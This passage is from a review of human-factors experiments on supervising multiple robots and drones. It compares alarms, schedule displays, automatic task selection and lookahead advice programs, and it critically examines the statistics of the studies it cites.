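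Five participants suggested putting the warnings on the map, next to the robots concerned. This seems sensible, because looking at a warning would also show the supervisor the robot's surroundings. Four complained that redirecting a robot took too many steps, which a better warning would not change. Participants did find the task less demanding with warnings, whereas the Pittsburgh participants rated their workload about the same with and without alarms.

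A visual warning works only if someone is looking at the right part of the screen. A supervisor who is looking elsewhere can still notice a sound or, in a noisy control room, a vibrating wristband. The evidence that sound helps is weak. The beep in the maze experiment by Goodrich and colleagues came with a flashing icon, so the sound may not have been what helped. With eight robots instead of one, a single beep would also mean only that one of them needed help, and the supervisor would still have to find out which.

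### Displays of coming work

Supervisors can sometimes avoid a problem if they know when several agents will need them at once. The four-drone experiment tested displays that showed this, and *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2007) describes how well people performed with each one. Each drone had to reach a series of targets within set time windows. Participants followed the schedule, armed and fired the weapons, and changed the plan when new threats or targets appeared. The quieter session had 7 unexpected events and the busier one had 13, some in quick succession.

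The table and the coloured timelines were the two simplest displays. The third dimmed everything except the times when the drones' demands on the participant overlapped, and suggested targets to delay. The fourth showed the ordinary timelines, but the system armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant objected, which they had up to 30 seconds to do.

In the quieter session, the choice of display made no significant difference. In the busier session, people with highlighted timelines scored significantly lower than the other groups, including the group with only the table. But the overall difference among the displays fell just short of significance (p = 0.076), and each group had only three people.

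Participants could ask to delay a target's time window. Approval was almost certain if they asked 15 minutes ahead and impossible at the last moment. In the busier session, participants with highlighted timelines appeared to request more delays than the other groups did.

An invented example shows how this could go wrong. Drones A and B are both due to fire at minute 20, so the display highlights the overlap and suggests delaying A. The participant requests the delay, which moves A to minute 23. This also pushes A's arrival at its next target from minute 26 to minute 29, when drone C is due to fire. The display highlights the new overlap, and the participant requests another delay. While doing this, the participant isn't dealing with what the four drones are doing now.

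*The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management* (Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, 2007) identifies several faults in the design. The suggestions removed one overlap without accounting for others this might create. The highlighting also looked the same for a forecast 5 minutes ahead as for a much less reliable one 15 minutes ahead, and busy participants treated the two as equally likely. Some kept asking for a delay until they got it.

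The display also emphasised the wrong problem. It highlighted overlaps, which meant that the participant would be busy and might miss a target. A drone running late would certainly miss its target, but the display showed this as a small mismatch on the timeline, which was easy to overlook next to the highlighting. As participants became busier, they relied more on whatever stood out, which led to more requests and made them busier still.

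Users of the fourth display seemed to understand the current situation best, perhaps because they had less to do. But they and the people with the table destroyed more wrong targets than the other two groups. There were only eight such errors in the whole experiment, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

Cummings and Mitchell also noticed two ways of coping with overload. One participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six. Two cases are not enough to recommend a strategy, but they suggest that a display of coming work could usefully show how long each drone can safely wait, so that a supervisor who has to leave one alone can choose the right one.

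### When a partial view works better

For a second experiment, Cummings and colleagues replaced the highlighting with a dashed outline and added a small diagram, called StarVis, beside each drone's timeline. The diagram was a grey rectangle if no problems lay ahead. Triangles grew from its left side for late arrivals and from its right side for overlaps. Each triangle's position showed the priority of the targets, and its height showed how many were involved. Participants could also tick a target to see, in yellow, how the schedule would change if they got a delay, which the first design had not shown.

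Fifteen people took part, divided among three versions of the screen. One version had no diagrams. In another, ticking a target showed how the delay would affect that target's drone, and in the third it showed the effect on all four drones.

People who saw the effect on only one drone did significantly better than both other groups, in both the quieter and busier sessions. Those who saw the effect on all four drones had more complete information about each choice but did no better than people without diagrams.

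A likely reason is that reading it took time and attention that these participants' drones needed. To judge one possible delay, they had to check four diagrams for changes and weigh the changes against each other. They switched the preview of a delay on and off an average of 18.2 times, compared with 8.7 times in the group that saw only one drone's schedule.

Observers also rated the one-drone group highest for situation awareness, but this adds little evidence beyond the mission scores. They based their ratings partly on missed targets and on how long drones waited at targets, so a participant who scored well on the mission would tend to get a good rating anyway.

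The best performers requested few delays and concentrated on preventing late arrivals. Scores correlated at −0.55 with delay requests and 0.55 with late arrivals prevented. This supports the view that overlaps were mostly a distraction, and Cummings and colleagues suggest removing them from the diagram. Good performance may also partly explain the low number of requests, because someone who has the mission under control doesn't need to ask for many delays.

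Supervisors sometimes need to see the whole team rather than one agent at a time. In Porat and colleagues' study, operators monitoring the health of their drones improved greatly when one screen showed all the drones and marked abnormal readings. They had to notice which drone had a fault, and a compact view of the whole team is good for that. The StarVis users had to decide whether to delay a particular target, and they usually needed to see only the effect on one drone. The one-drone version would leave out necessary information if a delay to one drone regularly caused serious trouble for another.

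### Does faster noticing improve the mission?

The alarms in these experiments clearly helped people notice problems. The evidence that they helped people choose among problems is much weaker, and comes mostly from participants doing worse when they saw one alarm at a time. StarVis helped people choose by showing what a particular decision would lead to. None of the alarms or displays clearly made repairs faster, and the Pittsburgh alarms may have made people slower to mark victims.

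The small amount of time saved helps explain why faster noticing did not lead to more victims found in Pittsburgh. Six robots working for 15 minutes have 5,400 seconds of working time in total. The alarms cut the time that faults went undetected by 277 seconds, so they could add at most about 5% to the robots' working time. Even if the robots spent all of that extra time searching, 30 participants might be too few to show such a small increase in the area covered. Finding more victims also required someone to spot them in the camera pictures and mark them on the map, which the alarms did not do.

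Faster noticing did improve the score in the Aalborg study, where robots lost points for every second off their route. Although this made the score very sensitive to small delays, the improvement was only about 2% of the maximum. Faster noticing should matter more when a short delay can cause a large loss, as when a drone is flying towards a hazard and the supervisor has only a few seconds to turn it away.

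Alarms also help much less when the supervisor is busy most of the time than when the supervisor has time to spare. If a robot stops while the supervisor has 40 seconds of work left on another one, and the supervisor finishes that work first, noticing the stop after 5 seconds instead of 30 saves no time.

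## Systems that choose the supervisor's next task

A busy supervisor gains little from noticing a problem sooner, but might still gain from handling problems in a better order. The most direct way to improve the order is to let the system choose the next agent. This works as planned only if people are as quick and accurate with an agent the system picked as with one they picked themselves, an assumption Lewis and colleagues call the "attention scheduling hypothesis".

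### Three ways to choose a robot

The second RESCU experiment tested a policy that ranks the robots' situations for each minute of the mission. Crandall and colleagues had computed this policy from the first experiment. Twelve students and postdoctoral researchers, none of whom had used RESCU before, supervised eight robots. After general training, each person practised and then completed a mission in each of three modes, in varying order.

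With free choice, participants clicked on any robot in a list. With recommendations, they could still click on any robot, but the policy's highest-ranked robots appeared in orange. With automatic selection, they clicked "Next" and the computer opened the robot with the highest priority, choosing at random if several were tied. In both modes that used the policy, participants could untick a box beside a robot they didn't want to deal with, and the computer would move on to others.

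| | Free choice | Recommendations | Automatic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the robot | Participant | Participant, with suggestions in orange | Computer |
| Selections that matched the policy | About 50% | About 60% | Over 95% |
| Interaction time compared with free choice | – | About 0.6 s longer | About 1.6 s longer |

Average scores were higher with free choice and with recommendations than with automatic selection, but the differences were not significant (F(2,33) = 0.50, p = 0.609). Participants followed the policy almost perfectly with automatic selection, but the predicted gain of nearly three points did not appear.

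The recommendations changed people's choices only a little. Picking robots at random would have matched the policy about 30% of the time, and participants matched it 50% of the time without seeing its recommendations. Highlighting the recommended robots in orange raised this to 60%. From the fourth minute on, the match was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than with free choice but rose and fell in the same pattern, so people seem to have followed their own judgement, with the highlighting occasionally changing their choice. The recommendations were therefore a weak test of the policy. Automatic selection is a much stronger test, but it also took the choice away, so a poor result could come from the policy or from the loss of choice.

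### Easier but less popular

After each mission, participants rated their mental workload from one to five. The ratings were significantly lower with automatic selection than in either of the other modes. Yet eight of the 12 people liked automatic selection least, and many were frustrated that they couldn't go to the robot they wanted. Eight people liked recommendations best. If the participants had chosen among the three modes at random, eight or more would have picked recommendations only about 2% of the time.

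These opinions are compatible, because giving up a decision saves effort but having to accept a result you disagree with is annoying. Nine participants did not consider the policy's recommendations ideal or important. One found them confusing and ignored them completely, and another saw no serious penalty for ignoring them. Several others said the highlighting had drawn their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed. For these people the recommendations also worked as an alarm, which may partly explain why the recommendations were popular.

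Three of the twelve people unticked robots during automatic selection. Some of the others said afterwards that they would have too if they had remembered how.

Lower workload could be valuable even if the score stays the same, because a supervisor who makes fewer decisions per hour may be less tired at the end of a shift. But the supervisor may also become so irritated by the system's choices that they stop cooperating with it. An eight-minute mission is too short to show either effect.

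### What the similar scores can show

The three modes had similar scores, but the experiment was too small to show that they are equally good. Suppose the difference between a person's scores in two modes had a standard deviation of 4 points (an invented figure). With 12 people, the experiment would then have had an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 3.5 points, which is larger than the whole gain the model predicted.

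The statistical test also seems to have been the wrong one. It had 33 degrees of freedom, which would be correct for 36 different people with 12 in each mode. But the study had 12 people who each used all three modes, and the usual number for that design is 22. The scores therefore appear to have been analyzed as if they all came from different people. This lets differences in skill add noise, which makes a real difference between modes harder to find, though a better test might still have found none.

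Supervisors who chose freely still had some help, because RESCU's usual messages marked the robots that needed attention. The experiment therefore compared aids with one another and doesn't show whether any of them is better than no aid.

The more sensitive mouse wheel made the city searches quicker, but it also made the model's original predictions inaccurate. Crandall and colleagues put the new search times into the model and checked whether a different policy would now be better. They found no better policy, but the predicted scores changed substantially. An organisation that relied on a computed policy would need to repeat this check after changing its equipment or software, and it might not notice a change as small as a new mouse wheel.

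Crandall and colleagues conclude that models that dictate where people direct their attention in time-critical work are likely to fail, and that designers should use them for guidance instead. That conclusion is broad for a study of one model and 12 people, and the experiment didn't show that guidance improves the score either. The better argument for recommendations is that all models are sometimes wrong, and a supervisor can ignore a bad recommendation more easily than escape a bad automatic selection.

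### Shortest job first with eight robots

Lewis and colleagues tested a simpler policy, which needs only an estimate of how long each repair will take. They used the simulated search for victims from the earlier alarm experiment, but with eight robots instead of six and faults that differed in difficulty. A robot could get stuck against an obstacle, respond to commands two or three seconds late, send a frozen camera picture, or stop updating its position on the map. In every case, the participant had to steer the robot to its next waypoint.

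Ten people tried the repairs in advance, one robot at a time. They fixed stuck robots and frozen cameras fastest. Missing map positions took them longest, because the easiest way to steer a robot to its waypoint was to find both on the map.

In the main experiment, thirty other people spent 15 minutes with each of three displays. The first showed all the alarms, so participants could choose which robot to repair. The second showed only the oldest alarm, and the third showed only the alarm with the shortest expected repair. Both revealed the next alarm only after the participant had dealt with the current one or given up on the robot. The experimenters told participants that finding victims was the main task and repairing robots came second.

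If directing people's attention had no drawbacks, shortest job first should have done best. Showing all the alarms should have come second if people chose better than at random.

| Average per session | All alarms shown | Order of arrival | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17 |
| Victims in view but never marked | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| False marks on the map | 1.13 | 2 | 1.2 |
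| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 389 s | 583 s | 478 s |

The marking times are probably totals for the whole session, since people in the earlier experiment took about 16 seconds per victim.

Participants did worst on most measures with the order-of-arrival display. They repaired significantly fewer robots than with all alarms shown, took longer to mark victims and made more false marks. Shortest job first worked about as well as showing all the alarms. Participants using it repaired slightly fewer robots and took longer to mark victims, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.061 for the marking times). They found similar numbers of victims with all three displays.

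However, people missed the fewest victims when the system presented alarms in order of arrival, and the most when they saw all the alarms. Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing which robot to repair took attention away from the camera pictures. That may be true, but people also repaired more robots when they saw all the alarms, and robots that keep moving pass more victims, so more victims probably came into view. Since participants found about the same number of victims with every display, they probably left most of the additional ones unmarked.

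A later experiment supports this explanation. *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) compared a display of all alarms with a shortest-job-first display. The experiment used six robots and 48 students, each of whom used only one of the displays. When the alarms were 90% reliable, significantly more victims came into view with the display of all alarms.

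The researchers drew different conclusions from the eight-robot experiment in two reports. In the first, in 2012, Chien and colleagues wrote that "operator attention can be effectively scheduled", because shortest job first was statistically indistinguishable from the best display on everything except missed victims. Two years later, Lewis and colleagues concluded that the two experiments together did not confirm the hypothesis. The eight-robot results support the first conclusion if an imposed order only has to be about as good as free choice, but they do not show the improvement over free choice that queueing theory predicted.

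### Why choosing was more frustrating in Pittsburgh

The participants in Pittsburgh rated their frustration significantly higher when they saw all the alarms than with either imposed order, but their overall workload did not differ. In the 2018 experiment, with mostly reliable alarms, people who saw all of them reported a significantly higher workload than people with the shortest-job-first order, and somewhat more frustration (p = 0.062). In RESCU, by contrast, people complained about automatic selection.

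Part of the contradiction may come from differences in what participants were asked. The frustration item on the NASA-TLX covers stress and discouragement as well as annoyance, and people answer it about the task as a whole. A panel with five yellow robots shows the supervisor five unfinished jobs, while a panel with one alarm shows only one of them. The RESCU complaints were specifically about not being able to select a particular robot. RESCU participants also rated the work itself as least demanding when the computer chose for them.

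The systems also differed in how strictly they imposed the order. In RESCU, the "Next" button chose the robot for every kind of work. In Pittsburgh, the system controlled only which alarm people saw. They could still select any robot through its camera picture, and many seem to have done so. In the 2018 experiment, people who saw all the alarms often selected robots from the alarm panel, but people with shortest job first mostly selected them through the camera pictures.

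It may also matter that repairs were the less important task in Pittsburgh. Supervisors probably mind less when a system organises their secondary work than when it keeps them from the robot they think matters most. None of the experiments tested this directly.

### Making people move on

A system can also decide when the supervisor should leave a robot. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested this as a way to stop people from staying too long with one problem. Their 48 participants worked in pairs, and each pair used 24 simulated robots to search for victims. Half of the pairs split the robots evenly, with 12 for each partner, while the other half shared all 24.

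Every pair did three 25-minute sessions. One session had no alerts. In another, the system used a message and a beep to suggest moving on whenever a participant had spent 30 seconds on a robot. In the remaining session, the system gave the same alert and, if the participant was still on that robot five seconds later, switched them to a different robot chosen at random.

The alerts had no significant overall effect on the number of victims found or missed, but they shortened the periods in which participants steered robots by hand. These periods averaged 29 seconds with suggestions and 22 seconds with forced switching. Participants also steered more often with alerts, so their total steering time did not change significantly.

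The pairs that had divided the robots were fastest at marking victims when the system only suggested moving on. They took an average of 88 seconds to mark a victim on the map after the victim appeared on camera, compared with 103 seconds without alerts and 129 seconds with forced switching. The differences across the three sessions were significant (p = 0.024), but times varied a lot from person to person (standard deviations of 59 to 71 seconds). In pairs that shared the robots, the alerts made no significant difference, perhaps because one partner could go to a robot while the other was busy.

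Forced switching probably interrupted a lot of useful work. The researchers chose the 30-second limit partly because people in an earlier experiment had needed about 35 seconds, on average, to mark a victim after selecting a robot. The system switched after exactly 35 seconds. A participant who needed 40 seconds to mark a victim would have had five seconds of work left at the switch. To finish, they would have had to find the robot again and spend perhaps ten seconds getting oriented, in addition to any time spent on the random robot.

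The measured time from selecting a robot to marking a victim fell with forced switching. This drop overstates the benefit of the alerts, because participants sometimes went straight back to the robot they had been using, which restarted the timer. According to *Teamwork in controlling multiple robots*, an earlier report on the same experiment, some participants welcomed the alerts but found the forced switches annoying.

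This experiment provides little evidence about whether a well-chosen order would help. The system tracked only how long someone had been with a robot, and it switched them to a random one, which could be in an area the team had already searched. A robot at the edge of unexplored space would usually have been a better choice. The results suggest that a reminder can help people who have stayed too long with one robot, but that moving them automatically can do harm if the system doesn't account for how close they are to finishing.

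### Why an imposed order does worse than expected

Lost situation awareness is the best-supported explanation. RESCU participants may have been slower with automatic selection because they had to work out the situation of a robot they hadn't picked, and this could also have contributed to the slow marking after forced switches.

The repair times in Pittsburgh fit this explanation less well. Once participants had selected a faulty robot, they repaired it about as quickly with an imposed order as with all the alarms shown. They marked victims more slowly with the imposed order, although they could choose the robots for that task freely. They may have lost track of the team as a whole more than of the robot in the alarm, because the alarm panel no longer showed how the other robots were doing. Lost awareness may also have affected repairs less, since the goal was always the next waypoint, whereas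 marking a victim required more knowledge of the robot's surroundings.

Another possibility is that the system sent people back and forth between distant parts of the building. Lewis and colleagues checked this by measuring the distances of the jumps between robots, as they had for the alarm experiment. In the eight-robot experiment, the average distances for the three displays were within 7% of one another and did not differ significantly, so Lewis and colleagues rejected the explanation. The measurement was rough, because it combined switches prompted by alarms with switches to look for victims. Still, if long jumps were the main problem, the average distance should have been noticeably longer with an imposed order.

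Losing the choice could also do harm in itself. People who decide to switch can finish a thought and prepare for the next task, while someone who is told to switch may still be thinking about the last one. This effect is hard to distinguish from lost awareness, because people look at the options when they choose. In RESCU, interactions also took about 0.6 seconds longer with recommendations than with free choice, even though participants could still select any robot. If that difference is real, losing the choice can't explain the whole slowdown, but Crandall and colleagues did not report a test of it, so it may be due to chance.

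An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people the next robot ten seconds before they have to switch to it. This would give them time to see what the robot was doing without giving them more choice. If this removed the slowdown, lost awareness would be the likely cause. If people were still slow, the loss of choice would be a better explanation.

The policy itself may also have been poor, as some participants thought. Shortest job first gets robots moving again quickly, but the participants in Pittsburgh were mainly trying to find victims. Suppose one robot needs 15 seconds of help in a corridor already searched, and another needs 40 seconds at the entrance to an unexplored wing. Shortest job first always picks the robot in the corridor, but a person who can see both alarms and the map may sensibly pick the other one. In RESCU, the policy's unexplained emphasis on correcting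 routes in the first minute conflicted with people's habit of using that minute to send robots into the building.

A bad policy probably isn't the main reason for the RESCU result, though, because the model's predictions fitted the result once they included the slowdown. The policy could still have had some faults, since the margin of error was wide with only 12 people.

The Pittsburgh results also suggest that a better order has some value. In two conditions, the system imposed the order by showing one alarm at a time, either in order of arrival or with the shortest job first, so comparing them isolates the effect of the order. Participants repaired 1.3 more robots with shortest job first, an 8% increase that just missed significance (p = 0.057). They repaired 0.8 more than that when they saw all the alarms and chose for themselves, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The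 most likely interpretation is that a good order helps a little, but imposing it cancels that benefit.

Either the loss of choice or the hidden alarms could take it away, because participants lost the choice and the view of all the alarms at the same time. A display that showed all the alarms but still imposed the order would separate the two possible causes. It might also work better than either imposed order in this experiment, since people could follow the state of the whole team while they worked.

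People may also fail to benefit from a queue because they don't follow its order. Lewis and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the queue less because it conflicted with what they wanted to do. The 2018 experiment makes this plausible, because people given a shortest-job-first queue mostly selected robots without using the alarm panel. If so, the comparison partly measures how well people work around a queue, rather than how well they perform when they follow it.

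Lewis and colleagues still expect that directing attention could help in more complex or stressful situations, where choosing among requests is harder and people rely more on automation. In their own experiment, choosing was probably fairly easy, since participants repaired only about one robot every 50 seconds. The experiment with 24 robots offers very weak support for this expectation. Pairs that shared all the robots found the most victims with forced switching, while pairs that had divided them did best without any alerts. But this pattern was not significant (p = 0.087), and the researchers found it only after excluding each pair's first session, a third of the data, to reduce the effect of practice.

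## Recommendations the supervisor may ignore

A recommendation can improve the order of work without taking away the supervisor's choice or hiding the other robots. Those are the likely problems with an imposed order. In RESCU, highlighting the recommended robots changed few choices and did not raise the score. By contrast, Rosenfeld and colleagues' lookahead program recommended specific actions, and people did better with its advice both in the warehouse and in searches for hidden objects.

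### Packing orders in a warehouse

In the warehouse simulation, robots carried shelves to eight packing stations. The supervisor took products off a shelf by typing in their codes, sent the robot away, and packed each order once all its products had arrived. If a product fell in the robots' way, the supervisor could remove it, which kept robots out of the area until it was cleared, or mark the spot so that they took another, possibly longer, route. Each session lasted 12.5 minutes and included 26 orders and nine malfunctions.

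The program recommended one action at a time, such as unloading a certain product at a certain station. It displayed the advice as text and played a recorded voice message. The advice changed when the supervisor completed the action or when a more valuable one became available. Participants earned about 25 cents for each order they packed but nothing for following the advice. They could turn the advice off, but none of them did.

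Thirty computer science students first did the task without advice. A week later, 15 of them repeated it without advice and the other 15 did it with advice based on looking one step ahead. In the second session, those with advice packed an average of 24 orders and those without packed 22 (p < 0.05). This difference is half of the gap between unaided performance and the maximum of 26, and it is large compared with the variation between these students, whose standard deviations were at most 1.3 orders.

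People without advice still had alarms. When a robot needed attention, it blinked for five seconds and triggered a voice message, and a log listed open requests in the order they arrived. The two extra orders are therefore a gain over ordinary alarms. Lack of practice is unlikely to explain the gain, because everyone had completed a tutorial, a short test and a full session before the measured one.

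### Better advice that people followed less often

Two further experiments tested whether looking further ahead produces better advice. Each had 30 new participants.

| Comparison | Average orders packed | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| One step or two steps ahead | 23.8 and 25 | 91.6% and 80.6% |
| Two steps or three steps ahead | 18.4 and 21.2 | 98.6% and 98.4% |

Looking further ahead led to significantly more packed orders in both experiments. The scores in the second row are lower because the participants and the orders were different. The researchers could not recruit more computer science students, so they recruited students from other fields, whose scores varied much more (standard deviations of 5.5 and 3.7 orders). With the original sequence of orders and malfunctions, looking two or three steps ahead gave the same advice more than 90% of the time, so they chose a new sequence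 in which the advice matched less than 85% of the time. The new sequence made a difference easier to detect, but probably also made the benefit larger than it would be for ordinary orders.

The computer science students followed two-step advice significantly less often than one-step advice, even though they packed more orders with it. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that people did not always understand the reason for the two-step advice. Such advice can prioritize a job that achieves little by itself, so a supervisor who sees only the recommendation may reasonably think something else is more urgent.

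The experiment with students from other fields casts some doubt on this explanation, because they followed almost all of the advice even when it looked three steps ahead. They may have relied on the program more because they had less technical experience or because the orders were harder. Habit could also explain part of the drop among the computer science students. Only their second session counted, and those who received two-step advice in it had learned the task with one-step advice in the first.

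An acceptance rate is also a poor measure of how much the advice changed people's behaviour. The researchers counted advice as accepted if the participant performed the action while the advice was on the screen, so the count included actions that people would have taken anyway. Participants saw about 56 pieces of advice per session. If they would have chosen the same action 80% of the time without help, an acceptance rate of 91.6% would mean that the advice changed only six or seven decisions, though that many good changes could still be enough to pack two more orders.

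In RESCU, participants often matched the policy even without seeing its recommendations, so measuring the effect of recommendations requires a baseline without them. Rosenfeld and colleagues report no such baseline for the warehouse.

### When people earned money for following advice

Before the later tests, the researchers timed 30 students who followed advice in order of arrival. These students packed fewer than 8 orders on average, while the averages in all the later tests were between 18 and 25. The difference might seem to show that bad advice cut people's output by more than half.

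The sessions differed in too many ways to support that conclusion. Students in the training phase earned about 12 cents for each piece of advice they followed, so following two pieces paid as much as packing an order. This gave them good reason to do whatever came next on the list, even if it delayed a nearly complete order. The later participants earned money only for packing orders, and most of those whose results counted had also done a full session the week before.

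Lack of practice probably did not cause most of the gap, because the students from other fields did much better even though their first sessions counted. The sequence of arrival alone is also an unlikely cause, because the people without advice who packed 22 orders had a log of robot requests in the same sequence, but nobody paid them to follow it. The most likely explanation seems to be a poor sequence combined with a reward for following it, which is also the researchers' explanation.

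A controlled comparison would pay everyone only for packed orders and randomly assign each person either advice that follows order of arrival or lookahead advice. The training phase was not meant to be such a test, but it does give organisations a reason to be careful about rewarding staff for following a system's recommendations, since staff may then follow them even when they can see a better option.

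### Searching with simulated and real robots

The search task had a different kind of uncertainty, because nobody knew where the next object would turn up. Ten robots looked for green objects that stood in for things like victims or fires, while the supervisor freed stuck robots, sent faulty ones for repair and checked possible finds. Rosenfeld and colleagues used a real office floor, a simulation of that floor, and a simulated factory yard from the computer game Counter-Strike. The real robots were wheeled vehicles 24 centimetres long.

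Each of the 44 participants did the task once with advice and once without, a week apart, and half had the advice first.

| Average result without / with advice | Simulated office | Simulated yard | Real office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Length of session | 40 min | 40 min | 15 min |
| Objects found | 31.2 / 37.7 of 40 | 30.1 / 34.1 of 40 | 7 / 14.1 of 20 |
| Area covered | 462 / 529 m² | 845 / 1,144 m² | 305 / 462 m² |
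| Time robots stood idle | 1,860 / 1,540 s | 1,455 / 1,053 s | 3,244 / 2,720 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 62 / 55 | 61 / 57 | 62 / 55 |

The advice significantly increased the number of objects found and the area covered in all three places, and it reduced idle time. Forty of the 44 people found more objects with advice than without it. Participants followed more than 95% of the advice.

With advice, people found twice as many objects in the real office, but only 21% more in the simulated one. The researchers suggest that advice helped more in the real office because real robots made people more nervous, and some participants said they were afraid of damaging the robots. Nervousness may be part of the reason, but the real sessions were also much shorter, had different participants, and had half of the robots start from a second entrance. Without advice, people found only 35% of the objects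 in the real office, compared with 78% in the simulated one, so there was far more room for improvement in the real office. The doubling comes from 12 people and isn't a good estimate of what advice would do elsewhere.

Most of the improvement from the advice probably came from sending working robots to better places or checking finds more efficiently, rather than from getting stopped robots moving sooner. The idle-time figures must be totals across all ten robots, because a real session lasted only 900 seconds. Ten robots have 24,000 seconds between them in a 40-minute session, so the 320 seconds saved in the simulated office were 1.3% of their time. That seems too little to explain the 21% increase in objects found. In the real office, the saving was still only about 6%.

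The effect on workload is less clear. In both offices, participants' workload ratings fell by seven points with advice (p < 0.1), short of the usual threshold for significance. In the warehouse, the average was 50 without advice and 55 with one-step advice, which was not a significant difference either. These results don't show that recommendations generally make the job easier, but they give no clear sign that reading and hearing advice makes it harder.

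### Six drones and advice learned from people

The search program had learned from robots that never broke down. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, tried to make the training more realistic by using recordings of people at work. In their simulation, one person supervised six drones looking for missing people in a small town. Participants had five minutes to choose settings and 20 minutes to search, and each scenario contained 18 to 20 targets.

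The drones' image recognition often mistook things like rocks for people, so the supervisor had to confirm each find. Two confidence thresholds determined what a drone did with a possible find. If its confidence was above the higher threshold, it stopped and waited for the supervisor. If its confidence was between the two, it looked more closely and sent an alert that would expire. The supervisor could change both thresholds, as well as the drones' speed and altitude, for each type of terrain. Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms and unnecessary stops but makes the drones more likely to miss someone.

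A first group of participants searched without advice. Barr and colleagues took the recordings of those who had found at least one target and replayed them in the simulator with slightly different choices. The simulated supervisor matched the recorded person's average speed and error rate. This produced about 1,000 artificial missions from a small number of real ones. The researchers then trained a model on the artificial missions to predict how well a mission would go from any given situation.

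During a search, the program listed the possible actions, estimated the result of each and showed the three best. The recommendations appeared in the same panel as the drones' alerts but in a different colour. An earlier version put them in a separate tab, and supervisors who felt they had to answer the alerts often missed the recommendations.

The researchers then tested the program with a second group. Each person completed four scenarios, two with advice and two without. Half had advice in the first two scenarios and half in the last two. With advice, people found 20% more targets (p = 0.04) and searched 26% more of the area (p = 0.002).

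Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which test only for an improvement. Two-sided tests, which also test for harm from the advice, would double them to 0.08 and 0.004. The increase in area would still be convincing, but the increase in targets would not be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The two groups had forty people in total, and the paper doesn't report how many were in the second.

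The record of participants' actions is more informative than an acceptance rate because it includes a comparison with how they behaved without advice. Participants changed the search settings or an area's terrain type an average of 2.25 times without advice and 6.75 times with it. Of those 6.75 changes, 4.25 came directly from recommendations and 2.5 were on participants' own initiative, about as many as without advice. The recommendations therefore seem to have prompted actions that people would not otherwise have taken.

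These changes could explain why the drones covered more ground. In simulated tests based on eight of the recordings, raising the thresholds led to the most finds in five cases, leaving them alone in three, and lowering them in none. With higher thresholds, the drones stop less often and leave the supervisor fewer images to check. But the experiment did not test the changes in settings separately, so some of the improvement may have come from handling alerts in a better order.

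People tended to prioritize the alerts the program recommended, but they also handled many that weren't on its list, partly because the list took a few seconds to update. A supervisor can answer a new alert before the program has ranked it, so even a short delay makes advice about the order of urgent tasks less useful. The delay matters much less for advice about search settings, which may affect the next ten minutes.

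Average workload was almost the same with advice (57.5) as without it (58.9). Participants thought they could handle 7.5 drones with advice and 6.8 without, but none of them tried to supervise more than six, so these estimates measure confidence rather than fan-out.

Barr and colleagues argue that learning from people produces better advice than learning from robots that never fail. This is plausible because much of the supervisor's job is dealing with failures. But they compared their program only with giving no advice, so the experiment can't show that the program is better than the earlier method.

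### Acting only with the supervisor's consent

A system can also offer to carry out its own suggestion if the supervisor approves. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared this approach, called management by consent, with manual control and with a system that acted unless the supervisor objected. Participants supervised up to four simulated drones. According to Cummings and Mitchell, they performed best and had the best situation awareness when the system waited for consent.

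Published accounts disagree about what the 2004 follow-up study found. Cummings and Mitchell report no difference between requiring the supervisor's consent and letting the system act unless someone objects. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) treats the 2002 and 2004 studies as evidence that consent works better. The advantage of consent is therefore less certain than the 2002 result alone suggests.

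Even a reliable advantage over manual control would not show that the suggestions themselves helped, because part of the benefit in the drone experiment could have come from supervisors having less work to do. With consent, the supervisor approves an action and the system carries it out, whereas people in the warehouse had to carry out the advice themselves. Comparing a system that needs consent with one that acts unless someone objects is more useful, because both do the work and differ mainly in the supervisor's part in the decision.

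Asking for consent also takes up the supervisor's attention. If each drone made one proposal a minute and the supervisor needed 10 seconds to check it, four drones would take up 40 seconds of every minute, and seven would need 70. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that consent can overload the supervisor in this way. A recommendation that the supervisor can safely ignore avoids this problem because the system carries on without an answer.

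Cummings and Mitchell contrast the 2002 result with their own experiment, in which people in the busier session did worst with the display that suggested delays. They consider that display the closest of their four to management by consent. The comparison is loose, because participants had to request each delay themselves. The suggestions also dealt with one conflict at a time, while the warehouse program compared the expected results of each action for the whole team. The quality of a system's suggestions probably matters more than whether it asks for consent.

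### Where to look and what to do

A recommendation can tell the supervisor which robot to attend to, what to do about it, or both. RESCU's highlighting only showed which robots to attend to. The programs in the warehouse and search experiments usually did both, so their results can't all be treated as evidence that directing attention helps.

| Task | Advice mainly about where to look | Advice that also chooses an action |
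|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | A certain robot is waiting for a command | Mark an obstacle so that robots avoid it |
| Search with ground robots | A certain robot has found an object | Steer one robot away from another |
| Search with drones | Handle a certain alert next | Raise the confidence thresholds |

Advice about where to look is enough when the supervisor will know what to do after looking. If a robot may have found something, its camera picture makes it obvious that someone needs to check the find. But if a fallen product is blocking a corridor, an alarm would still leave the supervisor to spend time deciding whether to remove it or send robots around it.

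Advice about what to do can also apply when no robot needs help. If two robots are searching the same room, both may be working normally, but the search program could recommend moving them apart to make better use of both. The drone program similarly recommended new search settings. A fault-based alarm system or a queue that only ranks requests would miss these opportunities.

The two searches suggest that this kind of advice accounted for much of the improvement. The ground robots found far more objects with only a small reduction in idle time, and the drone supervisors made three times as many changes to the search. Neither study reports how much each type of advice contributed, so the size of this advice's effect is unknown.

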